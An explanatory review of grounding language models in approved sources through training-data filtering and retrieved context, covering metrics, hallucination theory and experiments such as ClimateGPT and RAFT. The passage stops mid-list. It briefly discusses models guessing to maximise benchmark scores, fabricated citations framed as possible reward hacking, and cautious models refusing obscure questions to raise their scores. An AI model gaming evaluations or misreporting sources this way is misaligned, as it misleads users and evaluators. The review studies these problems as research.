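# Grounding language models in verified sources through data curation and context injection

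## What it means to ground a model in verified sources

A language model is a program that continues text, and today's chatbots run on one. Grounding a model in verified sources means tying what it writes to documents that some person or body has approved as reliable. Developers can do this at two points. During training, they can use data curation, which means cleaning the examples the model learns from and dropping those whose claims they cannot check against a source. Once the model is in use, they can give it approved text and tell it to answer from that text, which is called context injection.

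Language models need grounding because of how they learn. In pretraining, a model adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Google's dialogue model LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) learned this way from 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. This training rewards likely text, which is often true, so the models answer many questions correctly. But likely text can also be false. LaMDA's first draft of a reply about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne named her as an inspiration for Miró, though he worked from 1918 to the late 1960s and she held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported is called a hallucination.

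A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Some of this knowledge becomes outdated. Thoppilan and colleagues point out, for example, that the answer to "How old is Rafael Nadal?" changes every year. The alternative is to supply the fact in the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it starts to write, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents.

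Curation happens mostly during supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a pretrained model learns to imitate target responses that developers have paired with prompts. The obvious rule, filtering by source support, is to keep an example, or a claim in it, only if a document supports it. A rival rule, filtering by model knowledge, keeps it only if the model has already learned what it states. The rival rule is motivated by the worry that training on correct but unfamiliar facts may make a model hallucinate more, which *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) takes as its starting point. A well-sourced biography of an obscure chemist would pass the first filter but probably fail the second. The main dispute in this subject is which rule produces the more accurate model.

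### From an approved collection to a cited answer

Context injection starts when someone approves a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or a health service's leaflets. Any mistakes in that approval affect every later step.

Software then cuts the documents into passages, since a whole collection seldom fits in a prompt. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. The term retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, comes from their paper and refers to context injection in which a search step picks passages for each question.

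The search works by resemblance. One network turns each passage z into a list of numbers d(z), another turns the question x into a list q(x), and training pushes the lists for a question and its answering passage towards each other. The probability of picking a passage grows with the match between the two:

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

During training, Lewis and colleagues kept the five or ten best passages. In *Listen to the Context*, a study of climate questions, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) searched first for the five best pages, then for the five best 115-token snippets within them. A developer whose approved text is short can skip the search and send the same text with every question. A passage chosen for its resemblance to the question can be on the right topic but lack the answer. Researchers use the term "sufficient context" for supplied text that contains enough information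 for a definite answer.

Next comes an instruction. Thulke and colleagues told the general-purpose models in their comparison to base each response solely on the supplied references. Then the model generates. In the 2020 system it worked out how probable an answer y was given each passage in turn, and weighted the results by how well the passage matched the question:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

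Many systems put all the selected passages into one prompt. Either way, the model's weights still contribute to the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They count this as an advantage, and it does improve accuracy. But it is a problem for a hospital that approved a set of leaflets as the only source for patients, because the model can give them information from outside those leaflets.

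Finally, the model may cite its sources by attaching a web address, a passage number or a quotation. This arrangement also makes the system easier to maintain. Lewis and colleagues showed that swapping the document index updates what the system can answer without retraining.

### Early models that consulted or quoted sources

In the 2020 system, the search step chose the passages and the model used whatever it was given. Within two years, three laboratories had trained models to do some of the searching or quoting themselves.

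At OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built *WebGPT* by giving the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could issue commands to search, follow a link, scroll, or quote an extract from the page. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer using the question and the extracts it had collected. It learned the commands by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team used about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test a scoring model, which picked the best of several attempts. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

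LaMDA instead checked its own drafts. Crowdworkers used a search tool to research the claims in its replies, then rewrote the replies to match what they found. From 40,000 of these annotated turns, the model learned to turn a draft into a search query, and to turn a draft plus a search result into a corrected reply or a further query. In the Gascoigne conversation, it ran two queries, found nothing to support the Miró claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement. After this training, known sources backed 73.2% of its responses that made claims about the outside world. Thoppilan and colleagues note that this kind of grounding does not guarantee accuracy, but it lets a reader judge the reply by the reliability of its source.

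GopherCite, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, went furthest towards making the check easy. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to follow each answer with a quotation, and constrained the software so that the quotation matched the source document word for word. In an early case of filtering training data by source support, human raters judged whether each candidate answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it, and the fine-tuning used only answers that passed both tests. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

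### What "verified" can mean

The DeepMind title uses "verified quotes" to mean quotes that software has confirmed appear in the document. People also use "verified" in stronger senses, to mean that a claim has a reference, that the reference supports the claim, that an expert or authority has approved the reference, or that the claim is true. In practice, a claim can meet some of these conditions and not others.

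In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a built-in search engine, against Wikipedia. Citations accompanied 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was supported. The same caution applies to training data that comes with sources. For part of the fine-tuning set behind ClimateGPT, a language model for climate topics that Thulke and colleagues examined, annotators supplied only web addresses.

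A subtler failure is an answer that its source supports but that isn't true. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but judged only 22.4% of the same answers literally true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The researchers attribute part of the problem to the requirement that answers quote a source. Nobody publishes a page denying that Red Bull makes wings grow, so the model has nothing to quote for the true answer. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary questions, since TruthfulQA is adversarial by design.

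A quotation can also be accurate but one-sided. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training method rewards a model for picking references that judges will find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly.

Approving sources in advance may not close these gaps. Menick and colleagues thought a fixed list of trusted sources unworkable because even good sources such as Wikipedia contain errors and no list would cover every claim of interest. Coverage is less of a problem for a narrow service such as a bank's chatbot, but any list can still include sources with errors. Approval also applies to a document as it was on a certain date, and does not guarantee that the text is still current or fits the question.

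Researchers often settle for checking whether a source supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, and Nakano and colleagues give the practical reason. Judging the truth of an arbitrary claim is hard even with a search engine, while judging whether a given extract supports it is easier, follows a clearer procedure and produces more agreement between judges. That seems a good reason to train on support, but it doesn't justify presenting the model's answers as true. Nakano and colleagues also note that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which may lead people to rely on it too much.

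### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied text supports an answer's claims, while factuality is the degree to which those claims are true, whatever the supplied text contains.

Suppose an answer makes 20 separate claims, of which 12 are in the passage in the prompt and 17 are true. Faithfulness is 12/20, or 60%, and factuality is 17/20, or 85%. If the passage has no errors, all 12 supported claims are true, and the other eight are five true claims from the model's parametric knowledge and three false ones. A developer who restricts the model to the passage loses the five true claims along with the three false ones. If the passage contains errors and the model copies it exactly, faithfulness is 100%, but the answer is only as accurate as the passage.

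Thulke and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters more in a retrieval system, because models will always hallucinate about rare facts and a reader can at least check a faithful answer against its passage. This argument is persuasive as long as someone has verified the passage.

Factuality is also harder to measure than the definition suggests, because there is no complete list of truths to compare with. Thulke and colleagues instead used the evidence they could find in their whole document collection. They call the resulting score a lower bound because their search missed the evidence for some true claims.

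### Counting supported claims

Percentages like these usually come from one procedure: split an answer into claims, find evidence for each, and check each claim against its evidence. Min and colleagues set the pattern with FActScore, using biographies as the test and Wikipedia as the source. They count "atomic facts", short sentences that each hold one piece of information, because ordinary sentences are too coarse. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. For a single answer y,

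f(y) = (facts in y that the source supports) / (all facts in y)

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to. The definition assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well. Medicine fits them worse, if only because a wrong dose would cost a model no more than a wrong founding date for the clinic.

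Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also had a language model check the biographies using retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each chatbot, the best variant's score was within two points of the human score, although individual judgments were less reliable than the total scores.

Later methods keep the same basic procedure but change individual steps. SAFE searches the web for evidence and, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), excludes irrelevant facts from its count. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and penalises answers that contain too little. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) defines the score as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by an expected number K, capped at 1. If K is 20, an answer with three claims, all supported,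 has perfect precision, a recall of 0.15 and a score of about 0.26. Other methods aim to make checking more efficient. VeriFastScore, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), uses a small trained model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass, and *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and stores evidence for reuse.

Splitting an answer into claims looks sound, but checking those claims against evidence is less reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer. A similar check of 120 text segments in *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 9% of them, mostly minor. To test the evidence step, Amatya, Setty and colleagues, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), scored biographies with VeriScore's web search and then again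 with each subject's Wikipedia article as the evidence. For models that wrote at length, the switch lowered precision by about twenty points and changed their ranking. A true claim for which the search finds no evidence gets the same label as a false one. The researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Scores from different set-ups are therefore not comparable, and a low score may partly reflect a poor search.

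### What refusals do to the score

A refusal contains no claims, so its share of supported claims is zero divided by zero, and the evaluator has to choose how to score it. For example, if a model refuses five of ten prompts and has 60% claim support on the other five, counting each refusal as fully supported gives a score of (5 × 100% + 5 × 60%) / 10 = 80%. Leaving refusals out of the average gives 60%, and counting them as zero gives 30%.

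FActScore leaves them out. The human labels that Min and colleagues published for three chatbots of the time allow the same sum with real answers (InstructGPT is a forerunner of ChatGPT):

| Chatbot | Prompts refused | Refusals left out (FActScore) | Refusals count as fully supported | Refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 |
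| PerplexityAI | 9.3% | 71.5 | 74.2 | 64.9 |

The three rank in the same order under both rules, but ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by 21 points under the generous rule and by less than 8 under the harsh one.

Leaving refusals out of the average is the most common-sense of the three choices, but it still favors a cautious model, which can refuse to answer about obscure people and be scored only on famous ones. This matters for judging data curation. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of fitting fine-tuning data to a model's knowledge, and the methods with higher FActScores also had higher refusal rates. Curation can produce refusals directly. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, when a filter removed every claim from a training example, the researchers put an apology in its place, so a stricter filter gives the model more apologies to imitate.

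A refusal is sometimes the right answer, for instance when the approved text does not cover the question. *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering over Korean policy reports, therefore scores its 90 answerable questions separately as well as reporting a score for all 100. *Eywa* (2026) defines a score that gives zero for declining an answerable question. Both approaches need a reliable way to recognise refusals, which is difficult. *FactBench* (2024) reports that keyword rules did badly, and in *MARO* the automatic judge agreed with human verdicts on abstention in only 45 of 80 cases.

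Min and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage of refusals and the average number of facts per answer alongside any FActScore. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* does this, with separate columns for factuality, detail and abstention.

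## What theory predicts about training on true text and supplying it in the prompt

A language model trained only on true sentences would probably still produce false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

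Birthdays are the standard example. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model can only learn it from text that states it. Some birthdays appear in the training text hundreds of times, and others only once, in an obituary for example. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next example being new roughly equals the share of examples seen exactly once. So if 20% of the birthday examples appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. Pretraining teaches the model to answer about as often as its training text does, so it will give dates for these people too, and nearly all will be wrong.

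For N training examples, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate, and sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. The term m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about two points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With the same singleton rate but only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 90 points, so the bound is negative and uninformative.

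Miscalibration, δ, is measured here on all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability. It is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total under the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, and training would tend to make that change. Later stages of training can undo this calibration.

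The theorem rests on a more general result, that producing valid text is harder than recognising it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Use the model as a classifier by labelling a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and test this classifier on an even mix of true text and random errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

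The classifier can do little better than chance on birthdays the model has never seen, so its misclassification rate is near 1/2 and the bound on the model's error rate is near 100%.

Both results assume error-free training text, so checking that text more carefully cannot remove this source of error. Repeating a fact can remove it, because a fact that appears many times is not a singleton. A filter that discards repeated mentions along with unreliable pages might raise the singleton rate, though the theorem doesn't cover filtering itself.

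Simulations by Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, fit the theory. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, the model became less calibrated and in some cases its hallucination rate halved.

### Objections to the bound

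*Innovation* (2026) objects that Kalai and Vempala's original framework counts a statement as true only if it belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The later version avoids this by classifying texts as valid or erroneous, but it has to assume that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that the errors in a real corpus should increase hallucination, which seems likely but is not part of the proof.

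Invented references are harder to explain this way. Books and articles usually get mentioned in several places, such as a journal, a CV and a web page, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have still invented them. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is only a lower bound, so models can make more errors than it predicts, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The reply is sound, but it means that singletons don't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) also objects to treating hallucination as mainly a matter of confidence, because calibration alone cannot correct a model's mistaken picture of the world, and a model may misread even perfectly retrieved facts.

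Researchers also disagree about whether models must hallucinate. Some have argued from the theory of computation that every model will hallucinate on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that this will happen on an infinite set of inputs, but proves that good enough data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of such inputs as small as one likes. The proof holds whether or not anyone could assemble such data. Kalai and colleagues give a simpler counterexample to inevitability, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language, so it doesn't contradict the bound. The program resembles a very strict form of context injection, and it would be useless for most of what people ask chatbots.

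### When answering pays

A pretrained model's errors would matter less if later training taught it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

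The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

The expected score from answering is positive when p > L/(1 + L). Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes this threshold t, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t. The penalty L is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 for t = 0.9.

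The rule assumes that a model can estimate p for each answer. Kalai and colleagues added scoring rules of this kind to the SimpleQA questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on them. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Even good calibration may not be enough. A model that is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a less extreme case, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate. Reducing the error rate to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

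The scoring argument also does not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from the incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate their effects empirically.

### Correct targets that a model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning could create an incentive of its own, which *Stick to What You Know* describes with sets. Let W be everything that is true and K(M) the base model's knowledge, where the base model is the pretrained model before fine-tuning. K(D) is the set of all claims in the dataset's target responses that the accompanying prompts don't supply, so the model has to provide them from its own weights.

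Filtering by model knowledge aims for K(D) ⊆ K(M), meaning that the targets require nothing the model doesn't know. Filtering by source support aims for K(D) ⊆ W, meaning that they require nothing false. Neither condition implies the other. If the sources are accurate and both filters work perfectly, they treat a claim as follows:

| Claim in a training target | Filtering by source support | Filtering by model knowledge |
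|---|---|---|
| True, and the model knows it | Keep | Keep |
| True, but the model does not know it | Keep | Remove |
| False, but the model believes it | Remove | Keep |
| False, and the model does not believe it | Remove | Remove |

The argument for removing true but unknown claims from fine-tuning data is that training on them can teach a model to make up facts. Suppose a target gives the correct birth year of an obscure chemist, which the model hasn't learned. Training can raise the target's probability by storing that year in the weights or by making the model more likely to give some specific year whenever a question concerns an obscure person. Storing a new fact reliably takes a lot of evidence, and fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining, so the general habit may be much of what the model learns. The model then makes up birth years for other chemists. This can happen even though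 the original target is true, because a model that hasn't learned the year has no way to distinguish the correct one from an incorrect one.

This argument predicts only the direction of the effect. It can't tell us how many unknown claims a dataset can contain before the model picks up the habit, or whether the model also stores enough of those claims to make training on them worthwhile. Some researchers propose a different mechanism, in which fine-tuning damages the model's knowledge of facts it had already learned.

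Nobody can observe K(M) directly, so developers have to infer it from the model's answers or probabilities. The yes-or-no definition fits badly when a model recalls a fact under one wording but not another. K(M) can also contain false beliefs, which is why the third row of the table matters. A developer who cares about both problems could require a claim to pass both filters, though this would discard more data.

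The definition of K(D) also suggests a way to avoid part of the conflict between the two filters, which is sharpest when the model has to answer from memory. If the training prompt includes the chemist's biography, the model no longer needs to have memorized the birth year, and the same target now trains it to take the year from the biography.

### Deciding whether to follow the supplied text

A model with a document in its prompt may have two answers available, one from the document and one from its weights. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term "situated faithfulness" for the ability to answer correctly whether or not the supplied text is correct. They ask each question once with correct text and once with false text, and average the two accuracies:

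SF = (Acc_t + Acc_f)/2

Accuracy with correct text, Acc_t, can reach 100%. Accuracy with false text, Acc_f, cannot exceed the model's accuracy with no text, since a false passage doesn't help with a question the model would otherwise get wrong. GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 70.8% of the questions correctly from memory, so the highest average it could reach across the two conditions was (100 + 70.8)/2, or 85.4%. When the researchers put the text in the prompt, it scored 53.9%, worse than with no text, because it usually followed the false passages. Having the model weigh the text against its own knowledge raised the score to about 78%.

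That average gives false and correct text equal weight, which makes sense for a stress test but is a poor guide to a carefully approved collection. Suppose the collection gives the right answer 95% of the time and memory gives it 70% of the time, including on the questions where the collection is wrong. A model that always follows the text scores 95%. One that detects every false passage and uses memory instead scores 95 + 5 × 0.70, or 98.5%. Second-guessing the text can therefore gain at most 3.5 points, and a model loses all of that gain if it replaces the right answer with a wrong one on about 4% of the correct passages. Deference looks like the rational default for a good collection, but the case for it weakens quickly if someone has altered the documents or let them go out of date.

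A model can still do better than a blanket policy if it is unusually sure of a particular fact. Huang and colleagues tested simple rules for choosing between the model's own answer and the text. GPT-4o scored 74.3% when it kept its own answer whenever its confidence in that answer passed a threshold, but only 62.1% when it followed the text whenever its confidence in the text passed a threshold. The models were apparently better at judging their own knowledge than at judging a document.

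Their set-up assumes that the text always contains an answer, right or wrong, and gives no credit for abstaining, but an approved collection will have gaps.

### An illustration with 1,000 questions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the approved text covers 600 of 1,000 questions and that answers based on it are right 95% of the time. That gives 570 right answers and 30 wrong ones. If the model answers the other 400 from memory and is right 70% of the time, it adds 280 right answers and 120 wrong ones.

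The last row of the table also assumes that the model can split those 400 questions into 200 on which its memory is 90% accurate and 200 on which it is 50% accurate. Its memory is still 70% accurate overall.

| Policy for the 400 uncovered questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | Plain accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all from memory | 850 | 150 | 0 | 85% | 400 |
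| Abstain on all | 570 | 30 | 400 | 57% | 480 |
| Answer only the 200 surer ones | 750 | 50 | 200 | 75% | 600 |

Answering all 400 questions from memory scores best on plain accuracy. With a penalty of 3 per error (t = 0.75), abstaining on all of them is better, scoring 480 to 400. The two policies tie at a penalty of 280/120, or about 2.3, which corresponds to t = 0.70, the accuracy of the model's memory. A trivia app could reasonably set the penalty below that, while a hospital would presumably set it far higher. The selective policy beats both at a penalty of 3, but only if the model can tell its more reliable answers from the rest.

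None of the inputs to this table come from theory. A model's memory may be much less accurate on questions outside the approved text, since those could be more obscure. The model may also treat an uncovered question as covered when a passage is on the right topic but lacks the answer. Fine-tuning could change both how accurate the model's memory is and how often it abstains, and only experiments can show by how much.

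## Training experiments that filter examples by source support

The most direct test of filtering by source support used ClimateGPT, a language model for climate topics. Its developers had fine-tuned it on answers that people wrote from approved documents. Thulke and colleagues later measured how well the accompanying passages supported those answers, then retrained the model without the part of the data that contained the worst-supported ones.

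### How ClimateGPT's examples got their passages

Three groups supplied the climate examples. Interviews with a senior scientist produced 74, early-career climate scientists wrote 403, and 99 non-expert annotators wrote 9,663. The non-experts worked mainly from government websites and the summary sections of reports by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. According to the original paper, *ClimateGPT* (2024), the developers repeated the climate examples many times in training, so the non-experts' work made up about 54% of the fine-tuning data, counting repeats.

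The scientists recorded the paragraphs behind their answers, but the non-experts recorded only web addresses. The developers chose this approach because they worried that annotators who had to copy out a passage would restrict themselves to it, and that the extra work would reduce the amount of data.

The developers therefore used software to guess the passage afterwards. It downloaded each cited page, cut it into chunks, and scored every chunk on its similarity to the question, similarity to the answer, and the numbers it shared with the answer. The highest-scoring chunk went into the training prompt as the source. The developers also added up to four distractors, passages that resemble the question but do not help answer it, so the model would learn to ignore irrelevant search results.

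Thulke and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how well the text in the prompt supported the claims in the written answers. Closed-ended tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, include their source in the prompt from the start, unlike open-ended questions.

| Part of the climate data | Examples | Claims per answer | Claim support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior expert, with passages | 74 | 8.6 | 93% |
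| Experts, with passages | 403 | 13.1 | 52% |
| Non-experts, closed-ended | 1,160 | 10.0 | 90% |
| Non-experts, closed-ended, distractors added | 1,024 | 9.6 | 91% |
| Non-experts, open-ended, passage chosen by software | 2,368 | 19.0 | 43% |

The experts' figure is low because they had supplied passages only for the crucial claims. The non-experts' open-ended answers averaged 19 claims, which is a lot for one chunk to support. The claims outside the supported 43% could still be true, and many may have come from elsewhere on the cited page. But the model could see only the chunk, so it was learning to produce answers in which more than half the claims came from outside the text it was given.

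### Retraining without the mismatched passages

The original 7-billion-parameter model had learned to make almost no use of retrieved passages in its prompt. The passages supported 30% of its claims, and they would still have supported 25% by coincidence if the model had not been given them.

Thulke and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on four smaller data mixtures. "Grounded" here means the non-experts' open-ended and closed-ended examples with added passages.

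| Non-expert data removed | Claims per answer | Claim support |
|---|---|---|
| None (original ClimateGPT) | 21.1 | 30% |
| Grounded | 19.2 | 57% |
| Grounded and closed-ended | 18.9 | 49% |
| Grounded and open-ended | 20.1 | 58% |
| All of it | 20.4 | 53% |

Removing the grounded examples nearly doubled faithfulness. Also removing the remaining closed-ended examples lowered it to 49%, which suggests that practice at summarising a supplied text carries over to answering from retrieved passages. The researchers named the 57% model ClimateGPT Faithful+. They kept the other open-ended examples in its training data because they expected them to help in ways the metric didn't capture.

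Each mixture was probably trained only once, since one run took about four hours on four processors and the total of 64 processor-hours is enough for four runs. Differences of a few points in the table could therefore be due to chance, though a 27-point jump is hard to explain that way.

Two further checks are consistent with the main result. On 1,013 questions about climate policy documents, claim support rose from 44% to 58%. The researchers also used LettuceDetect, a separate classifier that marks unsupported words. The share of answers with no marked words, which they counted as fully faithful, rose from 6% to 34%.

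Nobody carried out a full human evaluation, and tests of the claim checker gave conflicting results. On 1,367 expert-labelled policy answers, the metric agreed with 93.7% of the "faithful" labels but only 29.5% of the "not faithful" ones, so it looked too lenient. On a set of claims paired with evidence, it correctly classified 99.7% of the unsupported pairs but only 20.6% of the supported ones, so it looked too strict. Thulke and colleagues call these results inconclusive, and the expert labels were noisy. I trust the direction of the change more than either percentage.

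ClimateGPT's remaining limits concern what the experiment removed and what it measured.

The filter removed whole subsets rather than single examples, so it discarded 1,024 closed-ended examples with 91% support along with the poorly supported ones, and apparently kept the experts' examples at 52%. It may also have removed less than it seems. The non-experts wrote 9,663 examples in total, which equals their 8,503 ungrounded open-ended examples plus their 1,160 closed-ended ones, so the grounded examples look like copies with passages attached. If so, Faithful+ still trained on the same answers, and the gain came from no longer pairing them with the wrong passages. The researchers also didn't measure what the model already knew, so the result can't show whether filtering by model knowledge would have worked better.

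A stronger starting model helped more than the filter did. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model with no such filter, scored 67% on the same test. Llama 2 Chat, which shares ClimateGPT's pretrained base, scored 48%, so 18 of the 27 points ClimateGPT gained only brought it level with Llama 2 Chat.

Factuality, measured as support from the whole document collection, improved less than faithfulness. It rose from 61% to 69% with retrieval but fell from 59% to 57% without it. Filtering trained the model to use retrieved passages, but there is no evidence that it made the model's own knowledge more accurate.

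One published example also shows that a more faithful answer can be worse. Asked how ocean ecosystems support biodiversity, the original model wrote a coherent paragraph with 19% support. Faithful+ scored 92%, but its answer went off topic to discuss the climate benefits of forests and the problem of monoculture plantations, because a retrieved passage covered them. The researchers did not score helpfulness.

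### Training with distractors

ClimateGPT's distractors could do little good because the passage meant to be useful often lacked the answer's claims. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) combined distractors with answers that came from a supplied document. Its method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, prepares a model for questions about one fixed collection, such as a company's software manuals.

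Each training example has a question, a "golden" document that contains the answer, and four distractors. GPT-4 writes the target response, quoting the relevant sentences and reasoning from them to the answer. In a fraction 1 − P of the examples, the developers leave out the golden document but keep the same target, so the model has to memorise the answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers alone, using Llama 2 7B:

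| Training and test | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no documents at test | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary, documents at test | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, documents at test | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

Giving documents to the ordinarily fine-tuned model made it worse on four of the five tests, so a model may need training with documents before they help. RAFT avoided that loss, but on the last two tests it did no better than a model that had learned the material and was given no documents. Quoting and reasoning accounted for much of the gain on the other tests. Without them, the Hugging Face score dropped from 74.0 to 59.1.

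The best share of training examples with a golden document was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025), which uses RAFT as a baseline, therefore treats the share as a setting to tune. But the tests behind those percentages always supplied the golden document, so they could not penalise a model for answering without evidence. A filter by source support would delete examples that pair a confident answer with only distractors. Having a model memorise answers makes sense when the source is a software manual that rarely changes, but much less when a hospital wants the model to stay within its leaflets.

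### Training on true and fictitious documents together

A false document on the right topic is harder to deal with than a distractor that is merely unhelpful, because it contains a wrong answer. In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) built 1,653 examples, each with a true passage, a fictitious counterpart written by GPT-4o, and a target answer based only on the true passage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 80% of these examples for 20 steps.

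After training, accuracy on held-out examples rose from 76.97% to 98.18%, or from roughly 38 failures to three on about 165 test questions. GPT-4o also rated the answers slightly above 9 out of 10 for depth and close to 10 for helpfulness. Final accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.97%, when tags marked the document boundaries, though the researchers had expected the tags to help.

"Accuracy" here means only faithfulness to the right document. The judge failed any answer containing details that were not in the true passage, and passed a partial answer as long as it added nothing.

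It is less clear how the model picks the right document. Lee and colleagues hope that it learns to use clues such as an old date or a similarly named company, but it might instead learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing style. They also acknowledge that generated falsehoods may differ from real retrieval errors. Every prompt contained exactly one true and one false passage, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where both are right or both are wrong. In an approved collection, the more likely problem is an outdated leaflet in the same house style as the current one, which the experiment doesn't test.

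### Training to cite and to refuse

None of these methods teaches a model what to do when the passages lack the answer. ClimateGPT's developers also had to abandon citations because an early version, trained to cite its passages by number, sometimes invented the numbers. *ClimateGPT* attributes this to the passages, which software had chosen and which did not always contain the details the annotators had cited.

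Trust-Align addresses both problems with pairs of good and bad responses. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built the pairs in four steps:

1. They chose about 10,000 questions from three existing datasets and retrieved documents for each.
2. They mixed relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 combinations. A question counted as answerable if the documents supported at least one of the expected claims.
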